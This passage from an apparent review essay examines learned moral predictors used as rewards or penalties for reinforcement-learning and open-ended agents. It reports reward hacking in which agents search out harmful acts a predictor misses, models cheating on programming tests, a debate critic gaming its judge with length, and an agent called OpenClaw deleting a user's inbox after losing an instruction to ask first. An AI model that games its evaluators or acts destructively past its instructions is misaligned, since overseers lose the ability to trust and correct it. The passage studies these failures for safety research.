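The pharmacy example shows where this answer works. Paying is worth 12 points and stealing 17, so the robot gains 5 points if it gets a theft past the predictor. If the only undetected theft requires a 4-step detour through the delivery entrance, it is worth 13 points and the robot steals. If the detour takes 6 steps, the theft is worth 11 and the robot pays. The robot's incentive to fool the predictor is therefore limited by how much it gains from doing wrong, and disappears if it gains nothing. This limit would not apply to a robot rewarded for its moral score.

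Banning actions that the predictor judges wrong fails when doing wrong is profitable. The ban does not make it harder to search for a theft that the predictor misses. If the predictor has a 2% error rate, a robot that tries 100 different thefts still has an 87% chance of finding one, and it will then prefer that theft to paying.

A threshold may make things worse. Lee and colleagues also trained one of the chatbots with a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs, whereas it had fallen when the reward was the probability itself. This may be because a harmful response that passes the threshold earns as much as a safe one, so training does not discourage it. Hard policy shaping in the Jiminy Cricket games had the same property, but there the threshold helped by removing noise from the scores.

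Two runs are not much evidence, and these chatbots received no extra reward for harmful responses. An agent whose task reward favours harm would have a stronger incentive to exploit the predictor's errors. A moral predictor is still better used as a penalty than as a goal, but mainly in tasks where honest routes earn nearly as much reward as dishonest ones.

### More judges and better-calibrated judges

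The simplest remedy is to use several predictors and have the agent act only if all of them rate the action as acceptable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of this research, reports that using groups of reward models reduces but does not eliminate overoptimisation. A model can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing to one judge, and the same tricks may work on judges from other companies.

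Lee and colleagues measured how many mistakes judges share. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed. If the two models' errors had been independent, it would have missed about 3. A search over 10 harmful responses would have a 44% chance of finding one that passes both judges, compared with 70% for Jev alone and about 12% for two independent judges. Larger models did no better on 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed and people had labelled harmful. No LLM judge they tried, including the most capable, caught more than one.

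A calibrated judge gives probabilities that match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If it gives 1,000 plans a 2% probability of harm, about 20 of them will be harmful. This helps a developer decide which cases to send to a person or a stronger model. But even if the judge in the search example were perfectly calibrated, an agent that profits from harm would look for those 20 plans. Once it has found them, far more than 2% of the plans it proposes will be harmful, and the judge will no longer be calibrated for this agent.

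Jev was well calibrated but had the same blind spot as the other classifiers. Lee and colleagues could reduce the share of harmful responses it confidently missed from 11.2% to 1.9% by raising the confidence it needed to decide alone. At that threshold, it had to pass 63% of all responses to a stronger judge, which removes most of the reason for using a predictor that takes less compute.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

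If overoptimisation grows as the agent moves away from its starting policy, a developer can limit how far it moves. Gao and colleagues tried this with a KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the agent reached the same gold score with or without the penalty, so the penalty kept it from moving too far but did not raise the best score it could reach. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

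Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far is too far. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly:

σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of human comparisons behind the predictor, and p measures how much of that data is relevant to a new situation. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data cannot support any further gain, and the agent risks exploiting the predictor's errors instead. Adding data helps very slowly. Increasing the relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the sensible limit on K from about 6.9 to 13.8, and the largest possible gain by only 41%.

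Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted effect of data, although a large model again took the place of people. The formula also describes average reward and assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, which may not hold for moral disasters. A policy could improve on average while occasionally doing something terrible.

Another approach, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward as long as a trusted policy is acting. If the correlation is ρ, it follows that:

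true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

Proxy and true gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the new policy behaves from the trusted one. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a √χ² of 1.2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08. If the agent doubles its proxy gain but √χ² rises to 4, the true reward could be as much as 0.8 below the trusted policy's.

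Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL divergence when an agent often chooses acts that the trusted policy rarely chooses. If the trusted policy steals once in 1,000 choices and the agent always steals, the KL divergence is 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence is 999. A limit on chi-squared divergence would therefore do more to stop an agent from repeatedly exploiting a rare mistake by the predictor.

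*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also relies on a trusted policy. It proves that a corrected proxy and the true reward cannot give opposite rankings of the trusted policy and the policy that is best under the corrected proxy. That would rule out the worst outcome, in which the trained agent scores higher than the trusted policy but behaves worse.

All of these methods need a trustworthy policy. They also limit what the agent can learn, which is a serious drawback for an open-ended agent that must deal with situations the trusted policy has never encountered.

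### Retraining, clearer rules and debate

Developers can also collect new human judgements on what the agent does and retrain the predictor on them. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers have to check a reward on the agent's current behaviour, because accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence that the reward still works as the agent changes. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The search example suggests why. A predictor with a 2% error rate passes two of 100 harmful plans on average, so correcting the one the agent has found will often leave another. Each round also depends on people noticing the harm, and they may be reading the same innocent-sounding description that misled the predictor.

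Some hacking can be prevented more simply, by clarifying the instructions. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to their programming tasks, saying that the instructions take priority if a test contradicts them. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed, including one that had previously cheated every time. But the researchers knew exactly which conflict to mention, and in an open-ended setting nobody can list all the conflicts in advance.

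Debate gives the judge an opponent's view of each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With debate, the model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. More importantly, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training went on. That would be valuable for moral judgements, because developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

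Debate can also be hacked. A critic with no length limit learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer solved the problem but kept it from explaining complicated objections. Moral objections often depend on context, so they may take more words to explain than an error in a calculation.

A moral critic would help most by supplying facts the agent left out, such as that nobody paid for the medicine. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic saw only the question and the solution, both of which the judge could also read. To supply missing facts about the pharmacy robot's actions, a critic would need to observe the till directly.

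## Does the predictor still work in situations it was not trained on?

An agent can run into a predictor's mistakes without exploiting them, just by doing something that the training data did not cover. This problem, called distribution shift, can arise in four ways. The situations may be new, the program that describes them may word them differently, wrong acts may be rarer or more common than they were in training, or people may have changed their minds about what is wrong.

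The remedies differ too. A predictor trained without examples of dragons needs labelled examples that include them, but one given incomplete descriptions needs a better program to write those descriptions. If only the frequency of wrongs has changed, a developer who knows the new frequency can correct for it with arithmetic. If opinion has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong, and collecting more labels from the same period doesn't help.

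### Unfamiliar stories and bare commands

Frazier and colleagues' comic-strip classifier was much less accurate on *Plotto* and science fiction than on the comic. The paper's scores imply that it labelled 11.5% of the acceptable sentences in the comic as improper, compared with about 47% in each of the new collections. It also missed more of the improper behaviour, about 19% in *Plotto* and 15% in the science fiction, compared with 7% in the comic.

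Vocabulary may be part of the reason. In one acceptable event from *Plotto*, a man tries to clear a friend accused of a crime, and crime is presumably rare in a comic about good behaviour. The standards can also differ. Frazier and colleagues asked people to judge the science-fiction events by the norms of the fictional universe, so the right label for an act could differ from the one it would get in a child's everyday life.

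XLNet, a second language model trained on the same comic sentences, made the opposite error on *Plotto*, approving about 58% of the improper events. BERT had done better than XLNet on the comic, but XLNet did better on the science fiction, at 73.1% against 65.0%. Tests on the comic alone would not have shown a developer which model to choose for a new world, or whether it would be too strict or too lenient there.

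The Jiminy Cricket classifier was trained on everyday anecdotes and received only the agent's command as input, so both the situations and the way they were described were new to it. Suppose a player in a fantasy game stands at the controls of a dam, with people in the valley below, and types "turn wheel". The classifier might misjudge this action because its training data contained no dams, which more examples could fix. It might also misjudge it because its input, "I turn wheel.", mentions neither the dam nor the people, and no amount of training could supply that missing information.

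Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on scenes and choices from one set of MACHIAVELLI games and tested them on others, which had substantially different content but the same form of description. On average, the classifiers caught 89.6% of the cases they were trained to detect, although the one for unfairness, which had few training examples, caught only 66.7%. The average suggests that unfamiliar stories have only a limited effect on performance if a predictor is given the whole scene and has trained on similar text. However, the MACHIAVELLI and Jiminy Cricket results are not a controlled comparison, because the classifiers used different models and labels.

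### When wrongs are rare

Those classifiers caught most wrong actions but raised many false alarms, mainly because wrong actions are rare in the games. The table shows how this happens with a classifier that catches 90% of harmful choices and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones.

| Harmful choices | Harmless choices | Harms caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
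| 100 | 100 | 90 | 11 | 89% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 90 | 220 | 29% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 90 | 2,200 | 4% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row, but more harmless choices give it more chances to raise a false alarm. The counts in the last row resemble those for killing in Mujtaba and colleagues' data, which contain nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones. The error rates are illustrative. The real classifier for killing did somewhat better, since its reported scores imply that about 11% of its alarms were correct. The figure was about 1% for unfairness and about 45% for physical harm, which is much more common in the games.

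Mujtaba and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so its scores are suited to a world in which half of all choices are harmful. If such a classifier gives a probability p, and the true share of harmful choices is b, the corrected odds of harm are:

p / (1 − p) × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With 100 harmful choices to 20,000 harmless ones, the formula divides these odds by 200, so the probability of harm is about 9%. To flag only choices that are more likely harmful than not, a developer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.995, and the classifier would then miss more harms. The correction also requires the developer to know b, which changes as the agent learns. For example, an agent that discovers that theft earns reward will seek out places where there is something to steal.

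Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms less risky than misses because false alarms make an agent more cautious. This is reasonable for small penalties, but if flagged actions are banned, the chance that a false alarm blocks a task grows with the number of actions the task requires. Suppose a task requires 20 particular harmless actions, and the classifier wrongly flags each with probability 11%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 remain available is only about 10%.

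In a violent game where harmful and harmless choices are equally common, about 10% of the choices the same classifier approves are harmful, compared with less than 0.1% in a peaceful game with 200 harmless choices for every harmful one. If a developer tuned the threshold in the peaceful game to avoid false alarms, the classifier would approve even more harmful choices in the violent one.

### When people change their minds

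*Goofus & Gallant* has appeared since 1940, but Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because the social conventions in the comic had changed so much. They also removed overtly racist and misogynistic events from *Plotto*, a book from 1928, and kept 900 of its 1,462 plot points. Both choices were sensible, but they mean the test doesn't show how the classifier would handle behaviour that people once accepted and now condemn.

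Hendrycks and colleagues warn that moral norms change over time, and they strongly discourage using the Jiminy Cricket labels in deployed systems. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) lists changing values as one of four reasons why nobody can fully align a robot that keeps learning. A household robot with a predictor from 2026 might still be applying that year's moral opinions in 2046.

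The developer could collect new labels every few years, but the agent may have influenced the people who supply them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which human preferences adapt to what machines produce. If robots routinely read their owners' letters to be more helpful, people might stop minding and start labelling it acceptable. The developer could not tell from the labels alone whether people had thought the matter over or just got used to it.

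### Exploring away from the data

An agent with a single fixed task meets a limited range of situations, so a developer can eventually collect labels for most of them. An open-ended agent can keep meeting new situations, and its training often rewards it for seeking them out. Van Lier and colleagues describe robots that generate their own learning signals from novelty, surprise or growing competence, and use these signals to discover new goals.

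Suppose a predictor is wrong about 2% of the situations that resemble its training data and 30% of those that don't. If one in ten of the agent's situations is unfamiliar to the predictor, its overall error rate is 4.8%. If a reward for novelty leads the agent to spend half its time in unfamiliar situations, the error rate rises to 16%, although the predictor has not changed.

A situation that is new to the agent may still be covered by the predictor's training data. A kitchen is new to a robot that has just started learning, but the predictor may have been trained on thousands of sentences about kitchens. Early tests could therefore make the predictor look more reliable than it is. It becomes less reliable later, when the robot has exhausted ordinary activities and can earn novelty rewards only by doing things that few people have ever done or described.

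Sheth and colleagues use a definition of open-endedness that makes part of this precise. At time t, an observer has a model M of what a system will produce. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a product A. The system is *novel* if, for every t < t′, there is a still later time t* at which:

E[L(M at t, A at t′)] < E[L(M at t, A at t*)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, the system will always later produce something that the observer predicts even worse. The system must also be *learnable*, which means that an observer who has seen more of its history predicts its outputs better.

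An observer can judge what an agent does without having predicted it. For example, a new method of theft may surprise an observer who still recognises it as theft. Sheth and colleagues therefore say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment. They argue only that approval of what a system does now does not guarantee what it will do later. The learnability half of the definition is mildly encouraging, because it implies that an observer who keeps learning can at least improve.

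Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a basic tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended search sets up incentives and an environment rather than specifying a product, much as a regulator does for an economy, and the results can be hard to foresee. Ecoffet et al. also ask how a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple test, they suggest having a program discover as many new behaviours as possible for a robot without trying any that crash it into a wall. A moral predictor would have to help an agent explore without ever trying lying or stealing, which are much harder to detect than a collision.

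An agent that runs for a long time can also change the descriptions of its own actions. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, was working in a person's email account. To save space, the agent condensed its record of the task and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A moral predictor given only the sentence "I delete the email." would probably have rated the action acceptable, because deleting the email was wrong only in light of the lost instruction.

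### A model that chooses the tasks

The closest working equivalent of a moral predictor in an open-ended learner is the language model that Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used in *OMNI* to predict which tasks people would find interesting. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete.

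The program gives each task a weight based on learning progress, meaning how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. The language model GPT-3 takes a list of what the agent can already do and predicts which other tasks are interesting. The program multiplies the weights of the tasks GPT-3 predicts are boring by 0.001, then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights. The agent learned 82 tasks this way, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. It learned 55 with learning progress alone, including 9 interesting ones, and 4 with equal weights. Replacing GPT-3 with a perfect judge of which tasks were interesting hardly improved the results.

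In a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a model that compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects any that are not interesting enough. A moral predictor could similarly reject a task such as picking a lock before the agent practises it.

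A moral version would need a stricter rule than OMNI's. Suppose the predictor flags 1,000 tasks as wrong and approves one, all with equal weight at first. Multiplying the flagged weights by 0.001 makes their combined weight equal to the approved task's, so the agent would practise something wrong half the time. When the supply of bad tasks is unlimited, only a weight of zero avoids this. Checking tasks also doesn't check how the agent carries them out. The pharmacy robot can complete a harmless task, "bring home the medicine", by stealing. Mistakes are also more serious, because a wrong moral judgement may lead to someone getting hurt, whereas a wrong judgement about what is interesting wastes some training time.

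There appears to be no published test of a moral predictor in a truly open-ended learner. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), an agent learned from people's moral scores, but it chose from a fixed set of 50 described actions. The agents in the Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI experiments each learned a single game. Nobody knows how fast a moral predictor's accuracy would fall as an agent moved from one new task to the next.

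Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to test whether a moral predictor still works in new situations. A researcher would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices to see how far they diverge. If each copy had a moral predictor, and people regularly checked a sample of its judgements, the experiment would show how quickly the predictor became unreliable and whether this depended on the path the search took.

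### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A predictor would be safer if it could signal when a case was unlike anything in its training data. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, estimate this by training several predictors on the same labels from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree:

U = (1/m) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

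Here m is the number of predictors, pᵢ is the prediction of predictor i, and p̄ is the average prediction. If three predictors estimate the probability that an act is wrong at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and U is about 0.25. If all three estimate it at 0.5, the average is the same but U is zero.

When the predictors disagree strongly about a moral question, the training data usually did not settle it, so a person's answer would add information. If they all output 0.5, the data may have contained many similar cases on which people were divided, and one more opinion would not resolve the question.

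The method fails when all the predictors make the same mistake. They learned from the same examples, so they can confidently agree on a wrong answer, just as separate safety classifiers approved many of the same harmful chatbot responses. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty of neural networks is hard to estimate, and they also collect labels for the behaviour that differs most from the training data, whether or not the predictors disagree about it.

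An agent that detects an unfamiliar case can abstain, either by not acting or by leaving the decision to a person. In the earlier example, if the agent referred every flagged choice to a person who needed 30 seconds for each, confirming the 90 harmful choices would take about 19 hours. Sheth and colleagues suggest using simple monitors that pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, so that people see only the hardest. Not acting is not always safe either, for example if someone is waiting for the medicine.

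Abstaining is especially awkward for an open-ended agent because it is meant to explore unfamiliar situations. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search as an "ambitiously aggressive form of exploration" and suggests that existing methods for safe exploration might help. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the agent close to behaviour that is known to be safe, or limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. Either would give the predictor fewer unfamiliar cases to judge, but the agent would discover less. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximised at once, though they support this with examples rather than a proof.

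### Asking about things that have not happened

People can also judge behaviour before the agent tries it. Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, learns a simulation of the environment and uses it to generate behaviour for a person to label. It looks for four types of example: those on which the predictors' scores differ, those with very high scores, those with very low scores, and those least like the existing data. The high-scoring examples are meant to expose reward hacking, since a person may see that some of them are actually bad.

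In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started close to the trap. Predictors that learned only from what happened in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated positions inside the trap, collected labels for them, and produced an agent that always avoided the trap. However, the labels came from a simulated person who was always correct.

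Invented examples are useful only if people can understand them. A setting in ReQueST controls how realistic they have to be. In the trap test, ReQueST had to be allowed to invent positions that the agent could not have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, realistic examples worked best, partly because strange images are hard to label. A similarly strange example for moral judgement might be a story about a being that can copy itself and wants to know whether deleting a copy is murder. People's answers may be a poor guide to how they would judge a real case.

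*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent collected apples in a small three-dimensional arena, where it could fall off the edge. It behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and collected two of the three apples on average. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn to simulate it, and one person spent 10 hours judging simulated behaviour.

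The judgements took only about 6% of the time. Most of the time went into learning to simulate one small arena, and an open-ended agent would keep needing new simulations. At 170 hours each, one new environment a week would keep more than four people busy full time. A language model could write situations for a text-based moral predictor with much less work, but it might miss the ones the agent will discover.

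### The price of fresh labels

Retraining the predictor on what the agent does, which also slows reward hacking, requires a steady supply of labels. The comic-strip classifier became much more accurate on *Plotto* and science fiction after extra training on each. Frazier and colleagues say this took only a small amount of labelled data, but they collected five judgements on each of 1,700 sentences and discarded the sentences on which people disagreed. The 8,500 judgements produced 1,000 usable labels for two kinds of story. An agent that kept entering new worlds would need a similar effort for each, and the labels would arrive only after it had started acting there.

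Ecoffet and colleagues also think constant human guidance would be too expensive, and they propose guiding open-ended search with learned models of human preferences instead. People then have to answer fewer questions, but they still have to keep checking the learned model because it is itself subject to distribution shift.

Asking people for reasons might help the agent apply each answer to more situations. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn, 2024) proposes a "moral shield" that blocks any action not supported by the best reasons the agent has learned. When the agent makes a mistake, a person tells it what it should have done and why. If the pharmacy robot learned that it should have paid because the medicine belonged to the shop, the same reason would apply in a bakery. The agent would still have to recognise when a reason applies in an unfamiliar setting, and the proposal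 assumes that people give it valid reasons.

None of these remedies eliminates mistakes, so the harm a mistake can do also matters. Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground, where the designer can't prevent every fall but can limit the height of the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. They argue that the risk remaining after all safety measures should be limited, justified and open to reassessment. For an open-ended agent, Sheth and colleagues recommend restricting actions with real consequences until oversight improves. The robot could practise in a simulated pharmacy, where a theft that the predictor wrongly approves harms nobody. A person could then correct the label before the robot enters a real shop.

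## Whose judgement is being predicted, and is it the right target?

A person who corrects a predictor's label has to know the right one. People often disagree about which label is right, even in a text game with a written guide to what counts as harm.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues measured this disagreement for the Jiminy Cricket labels. They picked 210 scenes marked as morally relevant in the benchmark and had each one rated by five crowdworkers from a pool of 71. The workers read the 15 turns leading up to each scene and had the original annotators' examples as a guide.

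| Question | Workers matched the benchmark | Two workers matched each other | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scene morally relevant? | 81% | 73% | not given |
| Is the action good or bad? | 67% | 83% | 0.30 |
| The same, and does it affect the player or others? | 50% | 70% | 0.30 |
| The same, and how severe is it? | 24% | 35% | 0.17 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Workers agreed 83% of the time, but an α of 0.30 implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by labelling at random in the same proportions.

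Much of the mismatch behind the 24% figure probably reflects disagreement among the workers, since two workers gave the same full label only 35% of the time. The figure therefore does not show that the benchmark's labels were careless. Yet two of the benchmark's own annotators agreed on severity 95% of the time. A small team that works together can become consistent without the wider public sharing its standard, and the oracle in the game experiments is perfect only by the benchmark team's standard.

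A different group might have answered differently again, since 70% of these workers were white and 66% were liberal. Delphi's training judgements came mainly from educated, white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues report that it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Delphi also wrongly rejected 6.1% of the human rights statements about groups such as poor and homeless people, but none of those about gender or sexual orientation.

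### What people call wrong and what is wrong

Descriptive ethics is the study of claims about what people believe is right or wrong, such as "most people think abandoning a baby is wrong", which a survey can check. Normative ethics is the study of claims about how to act, such as "abandoning a baby is wrong".

A moral predictor learns to predict people's judgements, so its score of 0.95 for the pharmacy theft means that people would probably call the theft wrong. A designer who bases a penalty on that score treats it as a claim that the theft is wrong, because the penalty changes what the robot does. This matters when common opinion is mistaken. Jiang and colleagues give the example of smoking in enclosed spaces, which was once normal in much of the world.

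Talat, Blix and colleagues object to this step from description to prescription in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They first made the case against Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and the 2022 paper extends it to the ETHICS models. They argue that any moral verdict a system returns is a claim about how the world ought to be, whatever its developers intend. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey, but they make a guide to conduct inconsistent.

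Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that averaging many opinions yields the right answer. They argue that morality has no test like the scale that can confirm an ox's weight, which visitors to a fair guessed very closely on average. In parts of Europe, most people hold discriminatory views about Roma, and a predictor trained on their judgements could learn those views. Societies abandoned slavery because some people argued against the accepted opinion, but nobody can argue with a predictor, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

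Talat and colleagues' other main concern is accountability. The crowdworkers do not control the predictor or know what it will be used for, and none of them holds all the views it reproduces. The developer can say that the verdicts came from the public. Talat and colleagues therefore consider such models unsafe "at any accuracy", since a more accurate one would only copy the crowd more closely. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warn that evaluations focus mainly on this kind of accuracy, measuring whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios.

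In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They add that conflicting judgements are a normal starting point in moral philosophy. In reflective equilibrium, a method they take from the philosopher John Rawls, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. They acknowledge that Delphi does not do this, but its predictions could be used as input. They take no side on how to interpret an average of people's judgements. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could compare it to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, and someone who doesn't could treat the average as a first sketch of a morality that people construct.

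The comparison with a survey fits Delphi as a research tool but not as part of an agent, because a survey does not restrict what anyone does. In GALAD, Delphi's scores determined which commands the generator learned to propose. Jiang and colleagues list this experiment among Delphi's positive uses, although they do not endorse using Delphi to guide human decisions.

The comparison with marbles fails if people share a prejudice. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and 101 people judge it independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and asking more people lowers that further.

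Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that involve no moral judgement, just as a seat belt prevents injuries without a model of ethics. A spending limit on a household robot is one example. Such measures work well against dangers that a designer can foresee, but they help less with an open-ended agent, whose dangers are harder to foresee. Leaving out the moral predictor also doesn't make an agent neutral, because the pharmacy robot's task reward already ranks stealing above paying.

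### Wrong in one respect

An act is *pro tanto* wrong if something counts against it, even if stronger considerations favour it. Breaking a window is pro tanto wrong because it destroys someone's property, but it is right if a child is trapped in a burning room behind it. The Jiminy Cricket labels are pro tanto judgements, so breaking into a house is labelled bad whatever happened earlier in the game. The crowdworkers had read the earlier turns, which may explain part of their disagreement with the labels.

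A fixed penalty reflects the judgement that an act is bad but omits the moral reasons that could outweigh it. If a delivery robot loses 10 points for breaking a window and its task reward covers only parcels, it won't break the window to save a child from a burning room, because the rescue earns nothing. It will break the window to reach a parcel worth 50 points. A person who broke the window to save the child would also still owe the owner a new one, but the penalty gives the robot no reason to replace it.

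Rewarding good acts as well would give the robot a reason to save the child, but it could also let good acts offset serious harms. The Jiminy Cricket guide rates killing a person as 3 on the bad side and feeding a piranha as 1 on the good side, so an agent that added up these ratings could cancel out a murder by feeding a piranha three times. The ratings rank acts by seriousness and were not meant to be added.

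A predictor could instead judge the whole situation at once, as the crowdworkers did. Its single verdict would take the trapped child into account, but would not show which considerations decided it or let anyone change how much each one counts.

### Five foundations and three political profiles

MFT Patronus, Sagar's system for five of the Jiminy Cricket games, keeps different moral concerns apart. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The agent's Q-value for each action changes according to the labels of the state that the action leads to:

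Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 · Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

Each vice or virtue is 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the importance of foundation i. Sagar derived three sets of weights from a study that asked Americans about their politics and how much each foundation mattered to them. The table also shows each agent's average total of harm labels, as a measure of how much harm it did.

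| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Completion | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.118 | 6.43% | 0.79 |
| Moderate | 0.237 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.143 | 6.35% | 0.83 |
| Conservative | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 5.82% | 0.88 |

An act that only harms someone loses 2.6 points under the liberal profile and about 2 under the conservative one. An act that only violates sanctity loses 1.2 points under the liberal profile and 1.9 under the conservative one. These penalties are much smaller than the 10 points that the original artificial conscience subtracted for any flagged action. The weights in each profile add up to 1, so a person who cares intensely about all five foundations gets the same profile as one who hardly cares about any.

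The formula also lets virtues cancel vices. If beating up a cheat counts as both harm and fairness, the liberal agent gains 0.1 points for it. Scoring the five concerns separately makes this trade-off visible, but the formula still allows it because it adds the scores together.

With equal weights, the agent completed 6.29% of the games, compared with 6.55% for the plain agent and 5.00% for the artificial conscience. Its average vice score for each percentage point completed was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the plain agent and 0.10 for the artificial conscience. The political profiles changed behaviour less reliably. Harm followed the weights on care, as the table shows, but cheating did not follow the weights on fairness. Although the liberal profile gives fairness the most weight, the liberal and conservative agents cheated equally often, and the moderate agent cheated least.

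The profiles had little chance to differ in the games, because 487 of the 767 foundation labels were for harm. Only 130 were for loyalty, authority or sanctity, the three foundations that matter more in the conservative profile than in the liberal one.

The labels are another weakness. The language model Qwen3-14B labelled each event three times, and the majority label became the standard. The three runs agreed closely, but runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake. Sagar, working alone, checked 150 of the judgements, fully agreed with 106 and found 29 completely wrong.

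Qwen3-14B made one systematic mistake that affected the results. When a player of *Enchanter* tries to walk into danger, the game stops them with a warning, and Qwen3-14B labelled this as care. An agent could therefore earn moral credit by repeatedly heading for danger, and the moderate agent did this most. Without *Enchanter*, the agents' apparent gain in virtue almost disappeared, but vice was still lower, at 0.02 for the equal-weights agent compared with 0.06 for the plain agent.

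Even that reduction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same labels both guided the agent and measured its behaviour. The agent also had labels for the outcomes of its actions, while the artificial conscience received only the commands. The experiment shows that an agent can follow labels for several moral concerns, but not that a learned predictor could supply good labels in a new game.

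### Letting ethical theories vote

A developer who is unsure which ethical theory is right could let several theories influence each decision. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) explore this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Each theory has its own reward function and a *credence*, the probability that the theory is correct.

The obvious method is to average the theories' scores, weighted by credence. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it, in which case it will kill one. Under a utilitarian theory with credence 0.6, doing nothing scores −5 and diverting scores −1. Under a duty-based theory with credence 0.4, doing nothing scores 0 and diverting scores −1, because diverting causes a death. The weighted averages are −3 for doing nothing and −1 for diverting, so the agent diverts the trolley.

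If the designer had set the duty-based penalty at −10, diverting would average −4.6 and the agent would do nothing. Neither theory specifies how many deaths are as bad as one broken duty, so the agent's action depends on the designer's choice of units.

Ecoffet and Lehman propose two voting systems that avoid this. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited budget of votes and learns when to spend them, in competition with the others. Variance voting rescales the theories so that each has the same typical spread of scores:

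V(s, a) = Σ Cᵢ(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

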